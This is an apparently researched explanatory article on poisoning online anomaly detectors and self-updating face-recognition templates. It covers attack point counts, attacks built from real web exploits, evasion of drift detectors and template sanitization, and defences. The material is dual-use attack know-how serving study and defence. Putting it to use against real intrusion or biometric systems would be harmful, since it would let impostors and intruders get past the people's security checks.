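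With 100 points, this gives cells with a radius of 0.1r in two dimensions, 0.63r in ten and 0.95r in a hundred. In two dimensions, 100 points cover the ball fairly densely, so every new point has a close neighbour. In a hundred dimensions, they are so sparse that a new point's nearest neighbour is about r away, and the rule no longer limits the attacker much. The estimate explains the trend, but it is crude, because it can never predict a faster attack than average-out allows, and the simulation produced one.

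Kloft and Laskov give a firmer explanation for the levelling off. They prove that at least one best attack point always lies in the space spanned by the training points and the attack direction. With n points in the window, this space has at most n + 1 dimensions, so dimensions beyond that number don't help the attacker.

The greedy attack is the best possible sequence under the other rules, but nobody has shown this for nearest-out, so an attacker who replaced points in a different order might exceed the simulated speeds.

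### The attack on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov then tested the nearest-out attack on real data, because they considered the other rules too easy to attack to be worth testing. They recorded ten days of requests to a web server at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST and drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random to represent normal traffic. The targets were 20 real exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an intruder's code. They took the exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security, and adjusted details such as web addresses to match the normal requests.

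The features were the sequences of three bytes in each request, so the space had 256³, or about 16.8 million, dimensions. In samples of 1,000 requests, 250 combinations of features captured 99% of the variation, but even 250 dimensions is high enough for nearest-out to offer little protection.

A point in this space is not yet a request that anyone can send, and getting from one to the other took several approximations:

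- Searching 16.8 million dimensions directly is impractical, so Kloft and Laskov searched a space of 256 combined features instead.
- The detector scaled every request to a vector of length 1, because otherwise differences in the length of requests would have spoilt its accuracy. An attack point has to have length 1 too, which makes the search much harder. They solved the easier problem without this condition, scaled the result to length 1 and threw it away if it no longer lay in the right cell and in the ball.
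- Many vectors don't correspond to any string of bytes, because the three-byte sequences have to overlap correctly. Finding the string that comes closest to a given vector is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Since the best attack point is a combination of training points, they joined copies of normal requests together in roughly the right proportions. This makes the requests long, which could attract attention.
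- The request also mustn't cause an error on the server. One solution is to put the bytes in the body of a GET request, a common type that needs no body, so that the server ignores them. Another is to put them in made-up headers, which the server also ignores.

In the experiment, the detector started with 250 normal requests and a radius that gave a false alarm rate of 0.1%. For each of the 20 exploits, the attack continued until the detector accepted the exploit as normal. This took attack points equal to between 2% and 35% of the window's size, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. Progress was again nearly linear, at about half the speed of the theoretical attack on average-out. Kloft and Laskov attributed the lower speed to the approximations.

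The attack needed so few requests because the exploits were already close to the edge of the ball. In a separate measurement with 1,000 normal requests, their typical distance from the edge ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 radii, depending on the exploit. Scaling every request to length 1 probably helps keep these distances short, because it limits how far apart any two requests can be.

The exponential bound is also much less reassuring at these distances. With 250 clean requests, an attacker needs 45 points to reach a target 0.18 radii beyond the edge under average-out, and 50 if the detector never discards old points. For the exploits in this test, the attacker would have needed only about five more requests against a detector that kept every point.

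An operator would almost certainly notice an attack that moves the ball by two radii, because the ball would then only touch its original position and the detector would flag practically all the traffic it was originally trained to accept. The exponential increase in the number of points needed is therefore largest for attacks that an operator would notice anyway. At a displacement of one radius, the attacker needs 1.7 times as many points under perfect memory as under average-out, which is useful but not much of a barrier.

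### What the counts assume

All of these point counts depend on the radius staying fixed. Barreno and colleagues point out that a tighter ball is harder to move, since the displacement is measured in radii. If the detector at (3, 2) had a radius of 2 instead of 3, the target (7, 2) would be one radius beyond the edge instead of a third of one. With 100 clean points and perfect memory, the attacker would then need 173 points instead of 40. But the smaller ball would also reject more innocent points, and the false alarms might well lead the operator to widen it again.

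The clean start matters even more for a detector that keeps all its data, because the number of points the attacker needs is a multiple of n. Moving the ball two radii takes 6,393 points if the detector starts with 1,000 clean ones, but only 4 if it starts with none. Such a detector is most vulnerable just after installation and becomes harder to move with every innocent point it accepts. With a finite window, the number of points needed depends only on the window's size, so once the window is full, further years of safe operation don't make the detector harder to attack.

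Full control of the traffic is the least realistic assumption, and it favours the attacker. A web server also receives ordinary requests during an attack, and these pull the centroid back towards its old position. An attacker who supplies only part of the traffic moves the centroid more slowly and, with a finite window, can't move it beyond a certain distance.

### Adapting to change and resisting attack

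The accumulated old points that slow an attacker also slow the detector's adaptation to legitimate change. Suppose normal traffic shifts permanently to a new centre, close enough to the old one for the detector to accept all of the new points. If the detector never discards old points and already has n of them, i new points move its centroid a fraction i/(n + i) of the way to the new centre. Moving it 90% of the way takes 9,000 new points if there are 1,000 old ones, and nine million if there are a million.

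The two finite windows that are easy to calculate adapt much faster. With n = 1,000, average-out gets 90% of the way after about 2,300 new points, and oldest-out after about 900. The faster a rule adapts, the fewer points an attacker needs.

This is hard to avoid as long as the detector judges each point only by its distance from the centroid. It accepts both the attacker's points and the first signs of a real change because both lie inside the ball. Barreno and colleagues describe a general tension in which the more a learner takes from its data, the more an attacker can do with that data. They add that a gradual attack may be hard to detect.

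Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window as a compromise. Doubling the window size n doubles the number of points the attacker needs, but also the time the detector takes to adapt to real changes. They also consider a detector that gives each new point κ times the usual weight. Under average-out, both real changes and the attacker move this detector roughly κ times faster. As long as the attacker supplies all the new data, changing the window or the weights changes how many points the attack needs but doesn't prevent it.

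## How much does it help to cap the attacker's share and stop learning when false alarms rise?

A real web server keeps receiving innocent requests during an attack. Kloft and Laskov showed that these requests slow the attack and also limit how far the attacker can move the centroid on average, however long the attack lasts. They then added a safeguard that stops the learning when the detector starts to reject too many innocent requests.

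### Why innocent traffic sets a limit

In their model, each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and from innocent users with probability 1 − ν. The innocent points are drawn at random from a distribution whose mean is the original centroid c₀, and for the moment the detector accepts all of them. The detector uses the average-out rule, so each new point moves the centroid 1/n of the way towards itself.

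The attacker's best point is still the one on the edge of the current ball, in the direction of the target. Each attack point therefore raises the relative displacement D by 1/n, as before. An innocent point lands on average at c₀, which is now D radii behind the centroid, so it lowers D by D/n on average. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives

expected change in D = [ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

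The attacker's push is the same size at every step, but the innocent pull grows with the distance the centroid has already moved. The two cancel when (1 − ν)D = ν, so the expected displacement can never exceed

D_max = ν / (1 − ν)

This ceiling, measured in radii, equals the poisoning ratio, which is the number of attack points per innocent point. With one attack point for every ten innocent ones, the attacker can hold the centroid a tenth of a radius from where it started. Moving it a whole radius takes as many attack points as innocent ones.

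The gap between the expected displacement and the ceiling shrinks by the same factor with every new point. After i points from all sources,

E(Dᵢ) = [ν / (1 − ν)] · [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i]

With n = 1,000 and ν = 0.10, the centroid gets halfway to the ceiling after about 770 points and 90% of the way after about 2,560. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulating an attacker with 5% of the traffic against a window of 100,000 points. Over 500,000 points, the average of ten runs followed the formula closely.

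A larger window size n slows the attack but doesn't change the ceiling on how far the centroid can move. The ceiling is also the same for a detector that never discards points, where the growing number of stored points replaces n, but the centroid takes about 11,900 points instead of 2,560 to get 90% of the way there. Keeping every point made a very large difference against an attacker who supplied all the traffic and wanted to move the ball several radii, but it only delays an attacker who supplies a tenth of the traffic.

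The result may not extend to nearest-out, the rule that replaces the most similar old point. Kloft and Laskov left it out because an attacker could shift the centre under nearest-out and average-out at speeds that differed only by a constant factor. But that comparison included no innocent traffic. Under nearest-out, a new innocent point tends to replace another innocent point and leave the attacker's points in the window, so innocent traffic could pull the centre back much less and the attacker could shift it further.

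### The share an attacker needs

Solving the ceiling for ν gives the smallest share of the traffic with which an attacker can expect to reach a target:

ν ≥ D / (1 + D)

Here D is the target's distance from the edge of the ball, in radii. (One passage in the 2012 paper compares the ceiling with the distance from the target to the centroid, but its calculations for real exploits use the distance to the edge, which is the right one.)

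For those calculations, Kloft and Laskov used the distances they had measured for the 20 web exploits, with a radius that gave a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Six of the results show the range:

| Exploit | Distance from the edge (radii) | Critical share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Pajax Execute | 0.107 | 9.7% |
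| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Five of the 20 exploits need less than 10% of the traffic, and the other 15 need between 13.2% and 15.2%. An attacker will pick the easiest exploit that works on the target server, so the lowest percentages matter more to a defender than the average.

Just above the critical share, an attack is possible but slow. With a window of 1,000 points and a target 0.18 radii beyond the edge, an attacker who supplies all the traffic needs 180 attack points. An attacker with half the traffic needs about 200, and one with a fifth needs about 320. At 16%, the attacker needs about 550 attack points, spread over some 3,450 requests. At 14%, the centroid's expected shift stays below 0.163 radii, so it isn't expected to reach the target.

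Kloft and Laskov slightly overstate their result when they conclude that below the critical share an attack "fails even with infinite effort". The ceiling applies to the average displacement, and a single attack fluctuates around it. For n = 1,000 and ν = 0.10, their bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to 0.025 around a ceiling of 0.111. The attacker needs the detector to accept the target only once, so a patient attacker slightly below the critical share may succeed by luck. A large window reduces this risk, since with n = 100,000 the bound allows a standard deviation of at most 0.0025.

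### Adding a brake

So far we have assumed that the detector accepts every innocent point. In practice, once the ball has moved towards the target, it rejects some innocent points on the side away from the target, which would have pulled the centroid back hardest. Without them the pull is weaker, so the ball moves further and rejects more of them.

To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov set a maximum false alarm rate α. If the detector exceeds it, the attack counts as failed and the operator restores a safe state, with the centroid back at c₀. In an earlier version of the paper, the operator also switches learning off for a while.

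As long as the brake hasn't fired, the detector is rejecting at most a fraction α of the innocent points. This helps the attacker in two ways. Rejected points don't pull, so the pull may fall from (1 − ν)D to (1 − ν)(1 − α)D. And because the missing points come mostly from the far side, the accepted ones average slightly ahead of c₀, by at most α radii. This adds up to α(1 − ν) to the attacker's push. Dividing the largest push by the weakest pull gives the new ceiling:

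E(D) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For ν = 0.10 and α = 0.005, this is 0.1045/0.8955 ≈ 0.117, compared with 0.111 without the α term.

The expression equals β/(1 − β), where β = ν + α − να. Tolerating a false alarm rate of α therefore helps the attacker about as much as letting them supply an extra α of the traffic.

| Attacker's share ν | Ceiling with α = 0 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
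| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.108 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.170 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.316 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.010 | 1.105 |

Setting the false-alarm rate at which learning stops to 0.5% adds almost nothing to the attacker's reach, while setting it to 5% doubles the reach of an attacker who has 5% of the traffic.

The operator can't set α too low, though, because ordinary variation would then keep switching the learning off. To choose a value, Kloft and Laskov mixed innocent requests with attack points aimed at the WebDAV exploit, the most distant of the 20. After each new point, they measured the false alarm rate on 500 separate innocent requests. For each attacker's share, they recorded the highest rate across 10,000 steps and ten runs. They chose α = 0.005 as a threshold that wouldn't disrupt normal operation.

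### The two simulated attacks

They then simulated attacks on the average-out detector with the hardest and the easiest exploit, for up to ten times the window size.

| Target | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% (also 5% and 10%) | 16% |
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

(The paper's text gives the failed WebAdmin attack a share of 0.45, a misprint for the 0.045 in its figure.)

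The predictions fit well, although they come from the formula without α. Including α = 0.005 lowers the critical shares to about 14.8% and 5.0%. Both sets of predictions lie between the attacker shares that failed and those that succeeded, so the simulations can't show which set is more accurate.

The simulations support capping the attacker's share much more than they support stopping learning when false alarms rise. Kloft and Laskov report no run in which rising false alarms stopped an attack, and the attacks with 16% and 6% of the traffic succeeded. The exploits lie so close to the ball that moving it to admit them probably excludes little innocent traffic. For such targets, the false-alarm limit helps mainly by ensuring that innocent points keep coming in and holding the centroid back. The limit would matter more against a distant target, where the ball would have to move far enough to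 exclude much of the normal traffic.

### What the ceiling depends on

The defence first requires a real limit on the attacker's traffic. The defender can't choose the attacker's share, ν, and Kloft and Laskov argue only that generating 5% or more of the traffic on a highly visible site would be very expensive. Their argument doesn't cover a quiet site, or a busy site at night. Suppose a server receives 1,000 innocent requests an hour by day and 50 an hour at night, and an attacker sends a steady 20 an hour. The attacker's share is 2% by day and 29% at night. With a window of 1,000 points, eight hours of night traffic bring the expected displacement to about 0.145 radii, enough for five of the 20 exploits.

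Learning from a random sample of the traffic doesn't help, because the attacker's share stays the same. Limiting the number of training points per sender could help, but only if the attacker can't pose as many senders. Learning from the same number of requests in every hour would make the night-time problem worse, because it would give the quiet hours more weight. Learning only during busy hours would be safer, but the detector would have less information about normal traffic at night.

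The model also assumes that normal behaviour stays the same, with innocent points always averaging c₀, but detectors keep learning because normal traffic changes. If traffic happens to move towards the target, the detector follows and the attacker has less distance left to move it. An attacker who can't cause such a shift can wait for one. A target 0.18 radii beyond the edge requires a share of 15.3%, but after a natural shift of 0.08 radii in its direction, 9.1% is enough.

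A third assumption is that innocent data is symmetric along the attack direction, with as many points at a given distance ahead of c₀ as behind it. Without this symmetry, restoring the safe state could, on average, move the centroid towards the target. Real data may not be symmetric, particularly when the detector uses a kernel function to compare points. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge this but found that their predictions for web traffic were still accurate.

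Finally, the safe state must not contain the attacker's points. If the attacker was already sending points when the operator collected the first training data, restoring that data restores part of the attack. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes the same weakness in detectors that keep a replay buffer, a store of old examples reused at every update. A single corrupted example in the buffer affects all later updates.

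### Can the attacker trip the brake on purpose?

How much this helps depends on how the operator measures false alarms. In live traffic, the operator can't tell a false alarm from a real one without inspecting it. If the operator only counts alarms, the attacker can send junk far outside the ball, which raises alarms but which the detector never learns from. If ordinary traffic already raises alarms at a rate of 0.1%, the attacker can reach the 0.5% threshold and stop the learning with junk making up about 0.4% of traffic, less than a tenth of what the easiest exploit requires.

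The attacker doesn't get the exploit accepted this way, but the detector stops learning. As normal traffic changes, the detector rejects more and more innocent requests, until the operator raises the threshold or turns it off. Kloft and Laskov mention "red herring" attacks, which flood a detector with junk, but exclude them from their analysis.

Junk is harmless if the operator measures the false-alarm rate on separate requests known to be innocent, as in the experiment. The attacker then has to move the ball to stop the learning, which takes a substantial share of the traffic. But the operator needs many trusted requests. With only 500, three false alarms put the rate above 0.5%. A healthy detector with a true rate of 0.1% would raise at least three in about 1.4% of such samples, so an operator who checked a new sample every hour would stop the learning by mistake roughly every three days.

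Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new traffic, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate with confidence, and only then letting the detector learn from it. This makes the sample large enough, but the stored traffic also contains the attacker's requests, so somebody still has to establish which requests are innocent.

Trusted requests also go out of date. When normal traffic changes and the detector correctly adapts, it starts to reject the old trusted requests that no longer resemble current ones. This raises the measured false alarm rate, so the defence restores the old centroid, which no longer fits normal traffic.

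*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) examines a milder control for intrusion detectors that retrain automatically, in which a newly trained detector replaces the old one only if it passes a comparison on validation data. The comparison still avoided harmful replacements when up to 40% of the validation labels were wrong at random. But the experiments assume that nobody is manipulating the training data, the validation data or the signal that starts retraining, and the paper doesn't present the comparison as a defence against poisoning.

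### Telling an attack from a natural change

Ideally, an operator would stop learning only when a change in the data comes from an attacker. Researchers who study data streams call change in the data over time *concept drift*, and they have built many drift detectors, programs that watch for it and signal when a model should be retrained. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) defines adversarial drift as drift that depends on the model in use. The centroid attack fits this definition because its best points always lie on the edge of the current ball, so they move with it, while normal users' data doesn't depend on where the ball is.

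Ordinary drift detectors don't use this difference. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, note that these detectors measure only how much the data has changed or how many more errors the model makes. An attacker can therefore fake a drift to make the model adapt to false data, or send contradictory data during a real drift so that the model adapts too slowly. Isolated bad points may interfere with adaptation without raising an alarm. A coherent cluster of bad points is more dangerous because it looks like a real new pattern and gets past filters for noise and outliers.

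Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and reports a drift when the trend in its reconstruction errors changes. To resist poisoning, it reduces the influence of extreme examples on its training and ignores inputs that look corrupted. Korycki and Krawczyk compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, giving between 5% and 25% of the examples a wrong label. With the standard detectors, the accuracy of the model they were guiding often fell close to random guessing at the higher rates. With the new detector it never dropped sharply. (The paper's summary score is harder to interpret, because its formula measures a loss while the tables treat high values as good.)

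This is encouraging, but the wrong labels were random. An attacker with perfect knowledge would design points that the network reconstructs well. Like the ceiling ν/(1 − ν), the method also relies on the attacker supplying only a small part of the stream.

More recent evidence suggests that drift alarms are a poor sign of poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned the training of five classifiers on network traffic from internet-connected devices. One classifier set off 13 drift alarms without poisoning and 13 when 40% of its training labels were wrong. They also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned samples. Only one of 24 alarms did in one test that added noise to 40% of the samples, and none did when labels were wrong. These matching figures are hard to interpret, because around ten of the 24 alarms should coincide with a poisoned sample by chance.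 The low count may come from the way the study matched alarms to samples. The unchanged number of alarms is more informative, and it supports their conclusion that a drift alarm doesn't prove poisoning.

Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, typically a recent one and an older reference. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out exactly which changes this comparison misses, even with unlimited data. If both windows slide along the stream and have the same length, the detector misses any pattern that repeats with that length, because each window always contains one full cycle. A fixed reference window also misses repeating patterns if their average matches the reference. A growing reference window misses far fewer changes, as does a combination of detectors with different windows. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports a similar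 weakness in software agents that monitor their own observations in simulated environments. All three kinds of detector tested missed drift that rose and fell in a regular wave, and they detected steady drift only above a certain strength.

An operator can choose a window length that makes the detector ignore regular changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. The detector reported the weekends when they used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it ignored the normal variation and mainly reported the leak. A similar choice would stop a network monitor from treating every quiet night as an attack. But an attacker who knew the window length could avoid detection by following the same daily or weekly pattern.

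Some drift detectors measure distance from a centroid. CADE, for example, uses a neural network to turn programs into points and flags a program if its distance from the centroid of every known class is unusual. The most unusual programs go to a human analyst. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tried to make malware look harmless to a classifier while keeping it off the analyst's list of 500 programs. They hid a pattern in correctly labelled harmless programs, added those programs to the training data, and then put the same pattern into the malware.

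More poison sometimes made this attack less successful. The network has to keep the poisoned programs distinguishable from one another, and there is little room near the centroid of the harmless class, so it moves them away. In one test with a small network, raising the number of poisoned programs from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the malware's average distance from that centroid, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger network, the distance fell slightly. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker only a tenth of the original training data, so an attacker with perfect knowledge might well avoid the problem.

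*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested poisoning on another learned detector, an autoencoder, using sensor data from a water-treatment plant. This network compresses and reconstructs data, then flags whatever it reconstructs badly. Although the detector was retrained continually, poisoning failed to make it miss any of the ten relevant attacks in the dataset. Continual retraining therefore doesn't always make a detector easy to poison, though a stronger poisoning method might have succeeded.

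*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies a model that learns a series of tasks and checks each against the one before. It proves that the model still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number. This condition requires the attacker's share of the tasks to shrink towards zero, which is a stricter limit than a fixed cap, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who keeps sending 5% of a web server's traffic.

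## How did Biggio and colleagues use the attack to take over face templates?

A face-recognition system that stores an average of each person's images has the same geometry as a centroid detector for web traffic. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) used this similarity to show how an impostor could gradually replace someone else's stored face with their own. They studied face verification, in which a user claims an identity and the system compares the camera image with that person's template. The impostor claims to be the victim and presents a series of fake faces, for example printed on paper. Each accepted fake changes the template slightly, until the system accepts the impostor's real face as the victim's.

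### From a photograph to a template

The system recognises faces by *principal component analysis* (PCA), an older method that describes each face by its differences from an average face. It treats an image as a long column of pixel values z and computes the mean z_μ of all the training images. It then finds the directions in which the images vary most and keeps the leading ones as the columns of a matrix V. The image becomes the point

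x = Vᵀ(z − z_μ)

Each direction is a ghostly picture of a face, and the coordinates of x are the amounts of each picture to add to the average face. Computing z_μ + Vx reverses the calculation and turns a point into an approximate face image. The attacker therefore avoids a problem that Kloft and Laskov faced with web traffic, where it was hard to find a request that matched a given point.

During enrolment the system averages the points from n images of a person. The resulting centroid c is that person's template. The system scores a new image by its distance from the template:

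s(x, c) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − c‖)

A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The system accepts the user if the score reaches an acceptance threshold t. With *template self-update*, it also adds the new image to the average if the score reaches a stricter update threshold θ.

Solving 1/(1 + d) ≥ θ for the distance d gives d ≤ 1/θ − 1. The two thresholds therefore define two balls around the centroid, an acceptance ball of radius 1/t − 1 and a smaller update ball of radius 1/θ − 1. If t = 0.93 and θ = 0.95, the radii are about 0.075 and 0.053. An image 0.06 from the centroid is accepted but does not update the template.

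Two rates measure how well such a system works. The *false acceptance rate* (FAR) is the fraction of impostors' attempts that the system accepts. The *genuine acceptance rate* (GAR) is the fraction of the real person's attempts that it accepts, which equals one minus the false alarm rate.

### Stepping from one face to another

Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker perfect knowledge, which here means the PCA projection, the victim's template, the score, the update rule and both thresholds. Let xₐ be the point that represents the impostor's own face, and a the vector of length 1 that points from the victim's original centroid towards it. Each fake face goes on the edge of the current update ball:

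x = c + (1/θ − 1) a

This is the placement that Kloft and Laskov proved optimal, with the update radius in place of the detector's radius.

Since PCA is linear, the fakes are blends of two faces. Suppose the impostor's face lies two update radii from the victim's centroid. The first fake is then an equal mixture of the two faces. If n = 10 and the system uses the average-out rule, each accepted fake moves the template a twentieth of the way to the impostor. After ten fakes, the impostor's average face lies on the edge of the update ball, so the impostor could stop using printed fakes and let self-update finish replacing the template. An impostor who continues to follow the placement rule instead presents fakes that go past the impostor's face, exaggerating its differences from the victim's, and completes the replacement after twenty fakes.

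The number of fakes needed to replace the template completely follows from the formulas for the centroid detector, with the distance between the faces measured in update radii:

average-out: n ‖xₐ − c‖ / (1/θ − 1)

infinite window: n [exp(‖xₐ − c‖ / (1/θ − 1)) − 1]

where c is the victim's original centroid and both expressions are minimums.

The 2012 paper prints these formulas with θ alone in the denominators, which can't be right, because θ is a similarity score and the paper's derivation gives the distance the attacker can cover as 1/θ − 1. The mistake probably comes from the notation. Kloft and Laskov's introduction uses θ for a threshold on distance, and dividing by that θ would be correct.

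The difference between the printed and corrected formulas matters when an operator chooses a threshold. For n = 10 and two faces 0.1 apart, the corrected formula for average-out gives 19 fakes at θ = 0.95 and 49 at θ = 0.98, because a stricter threshold forces the impostor to take smaller steps. The printed formula gives two fakes in both cases, and its value before rounding falls as the threshold rises. Biggio and colleagues simulated the updates one by one, so the misprint doesn't affect their results.

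An impostor also doesn't need to replace the template completely, because the system accepts the impostor's average face as soon as it lies inside the acceptance ball. With t = 0.93 and θ = 0.95, this takes a shift of about 0.025 for the faces 0.1 apart, which requires five fakes instead of the 19 needed for full replacement.

### The experiment with 40 people

Biggio and colleagues photographed 40 people with an ordinary webcam, in two sessions about two weeks apart, with different lighting and facial expressions. They took 60 images of each person, 2,400 in all. They used ten images per person to compute the PCA directions and the templates, another ten to set the thresholds, and the remaining 40 to test the system.

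Biggio and colleagues set each person's update threshold so that no impostor in the threshold-setting images reached it, and the acceptance threshold so that 1% did. Even without an attack, the system accepted fewer than half of the genuine images for several people, though its false acceptance rate was around 1% for most people, as intended. The update threshold was so strict that most templates never changed.

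They then simulated the attack for all 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs of impostor and victim, with n = 10. Under average-out, most attacks replaced the whole template after 10 to 20 fakes. By the formula above, most impostors' faces therefore lay only one or two update radii from the victim's template.

Biggio and colleagues thought that an impostor would often be caught after more than ten attempts, so they looked most closely at the early stages. After five fakes, the false acceptance rate for the impostor's real face had risen from about 1% to between 10% and 20%, while the victim could still log in about as often as before. After ten fakes, the false acceptance rate was close to 50% for most victims, and the system accepted the victims themselves much less often than the impostor.

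In one pair that the paper follows in detail, replacing the template took 20 fakes, and after ten the system accepted the impostor 40% of the time. The rate was not higher, even though the impostor's average face was already inside the acceptance ball, because individual photographs scatter widely around a person's average. This scatter is also why the system rejected so many genuine users before the attack.

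With an infinite window, the attacker needed many more fakes to replace a template completely. The formula gives at least 18 fakes for faces one update radius apart and 64 for faces two radii apart, compared with 10 and 20 under average-out. The infinite window gave less protection at the start, and Biggio and colleagues still found a significant increase in false acceptances after a few fakes. With ten enrolled images, five fakes move the template 0.39 update radii, compared with 0.5 under average-out, and ten move it 0.67 instead of 1.

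When they repeated the experiment with n = 5, both kinds of system reached almost the same acceptance rates after half as many fakes. Enrolling more images therefore slows the attack, as a larger window does for a web detector.

### What the simulation leaves out

No genuine user logs in during these attacks. Genuine images would normally pull the template back, as innocent requests do in a web detector. Suppose the victim logs in once for every fake, every genuine image passes the update threshold, and the genuine images average out to the original template. With n = 10, ten fakes would then move the template about 0.64 update radii instead of one full radius, and further fakes would not be expected to move it more than one radius from where it started, however many there were.

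In this system the omission probably makes little difference. Most templates received no updates in normal use, so the victim's logins would rarely have reversed the attacker's changes. An impostor could also present ten fakes in a row while the victim was away. The strict threshold left the system open to poisoning while giving most users none of the benefit of self-update. Roli set out to explain why self-update works with this kind of zero-false-acceptance threshold, so the setting isn't unusual.

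Biggio and colleagues also did not use a camera. They assumed that one would accept printed faces, and they moved the templates by calculation. A real printout never produces exactly the intended point, because the paper, the lighting and the angle all add noise. The optimal fake lies on the edge of the update ball, where noise in most directions pushes it outside, so a careful impostor would have to aim well inside the edge. Aiming at 80% of the update radius, for example, would raise the number of fakes by a quarter.

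Many systems also try to check that the face is live, for instance by watching for blinking. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) argues that an attacker who can get past such checks has little reason to poison the template, because a printed photograph of the victim would work every time. This is a strong objection to the attack as Biggio and colleagues carried it out. The attack would still suit someone who can use printouts unobserved for one evening but must later enter in front of other people without one.

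Lovisotto and colleagues also point out that a victim who can no longer log in will enrol again, which undoes the attacker's work. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, describe this lockout as a side effect and suggest that storing several templates per person would reduce it. An impostor can avoid the lockout by stopping after about five fakes, but then gets in on only one attempt in every five to ten. Someone who only wants to shut the victim out could use the same method to steer the template towards any sufficiently different face.

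The PCA features are the most dated part of the study. Deep neural networks now recognise faces far more accurately. They turn each image into a point called an *embedding*, and there is no simple formula for turning a chosen embedding back into a face that an attacker could print. Self-update can still help with these newer features. In *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020) tested a network called FaceNet on selfies taken over a long period and found that well-chosen self-update methods improved recognition. Apple's Face ID also uses a form of self-update. It may keep the mathematical representation from a successful match for a limited number of further matches and then discard it. The 2012 results don't show that any such product is vulnerable. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues also attacked systems that store several templates per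 person.

### Undoing a suspicious run of updates

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which stops learning when false alarms rise, doesn't transfer well to face recognition. It needs a separate set of images known to come from the real user, and Lovisotto and colleagues note that a biometric system doesn't normally have one. It would also miss the early stage of the attack, since victims could log in almost as often after five fakes as before.

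Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, a review of biometric security, offered a countermeasure that needs only the history of the template. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a thesis by one of the review's co-authors, describes this *template sanitization* in detail. The system remembers the last k centroids. After each update it compares the new centroid cᵢ with the one from k updates earlier:

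keep cᵢ if ‖cᵢ − cᵢ₋ₖ‖ ≤ dₛ, otherwise restore cᵢ₋ₖ

It can also alert an administrator. The idea is that poisoned updates all push the template in one direction, while genuine updates vary more randomly and largely cancel out. If k genuine updates had the same length but independent random directions, they would typically move the template only √k steps from its starting point, compared with k steps for an attack. The limit dₛ has to lie between the two. A full-speed attack under average-out moves the template 1/n of an update radius with each update, so a limit of k/n update radii or more would never detect it.

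Russu demonstrates the method on a single impostor and victim. A few ordinary logins and failed impostor attempts came first and barely affected the acceptance rates. The poisoning attack that followed succeeded without sanitization, but with sanitization the system detected it after four fakes and restored an earlier template. The mechanism can therefore work, but a test on one pair can't establish how often it would miss an attack or undo a legitimate change.

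An attacker who knows k and dₛ can stay under the limit by placing the fakes closer to the centroid. Russu acknowledges this but expects it to take significantly more fakes. The number of extra fakes depends on how much genuine change the operator wants to allow, and some genuine changes are not random. Lovisotto and colleagues found that images of a man with a moustache formed a separate cluster from his other images. They criticise the 2015 work for never measuring how many legitimate updates the method would undo.

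A rough calculation shows how hard the choice is. Suppose a user grows a beard, and the new images average one update radius from the old template, about the largest change that self-update can follow reliably. With n = 10 and average-out, k updates move the template 1 − 0.9ᵏ update radii towards the new look. If the operator sets dₛ just high enough to allow this, the defence performs as follows:

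| Updates remembered (k) | Limit dₛ, in update radii | Full-speed fakes before detection | Extra fakes needed to avoid detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | 4 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 7 | 54% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 9 | 128% |

An impostor can evade a detector with a short memory by slowing the attack very slightly. A longer memory makes this harder, because growing a beard shifts the template by a limited amount, while an attack keeps shifting it. But a longer memory also lets a full-speed attack submit nearly ten fakes before the detector catches it, and by then the impostor in the 2012 experiment had close to an even chance of getting in.

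A lower limit makes the attack harder but causes problems for users whose faces change. With k = 4 and a limit of 0.2 update radii, an attacker has to use twice as many fakes. But the system would also keep undoing its updates for anyone whose appearance had shifted by more than about 0.58 update radii. Such a user could often still log in at first, because the acceptance ball is larger than the update ball, but the template would stop adapting as their face changed further. Glasses may be a particular problem. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested a different detector, which checked for successive updates in the same direction, they found glasses harder to distinguish from an attack than age, pose or facial hair.

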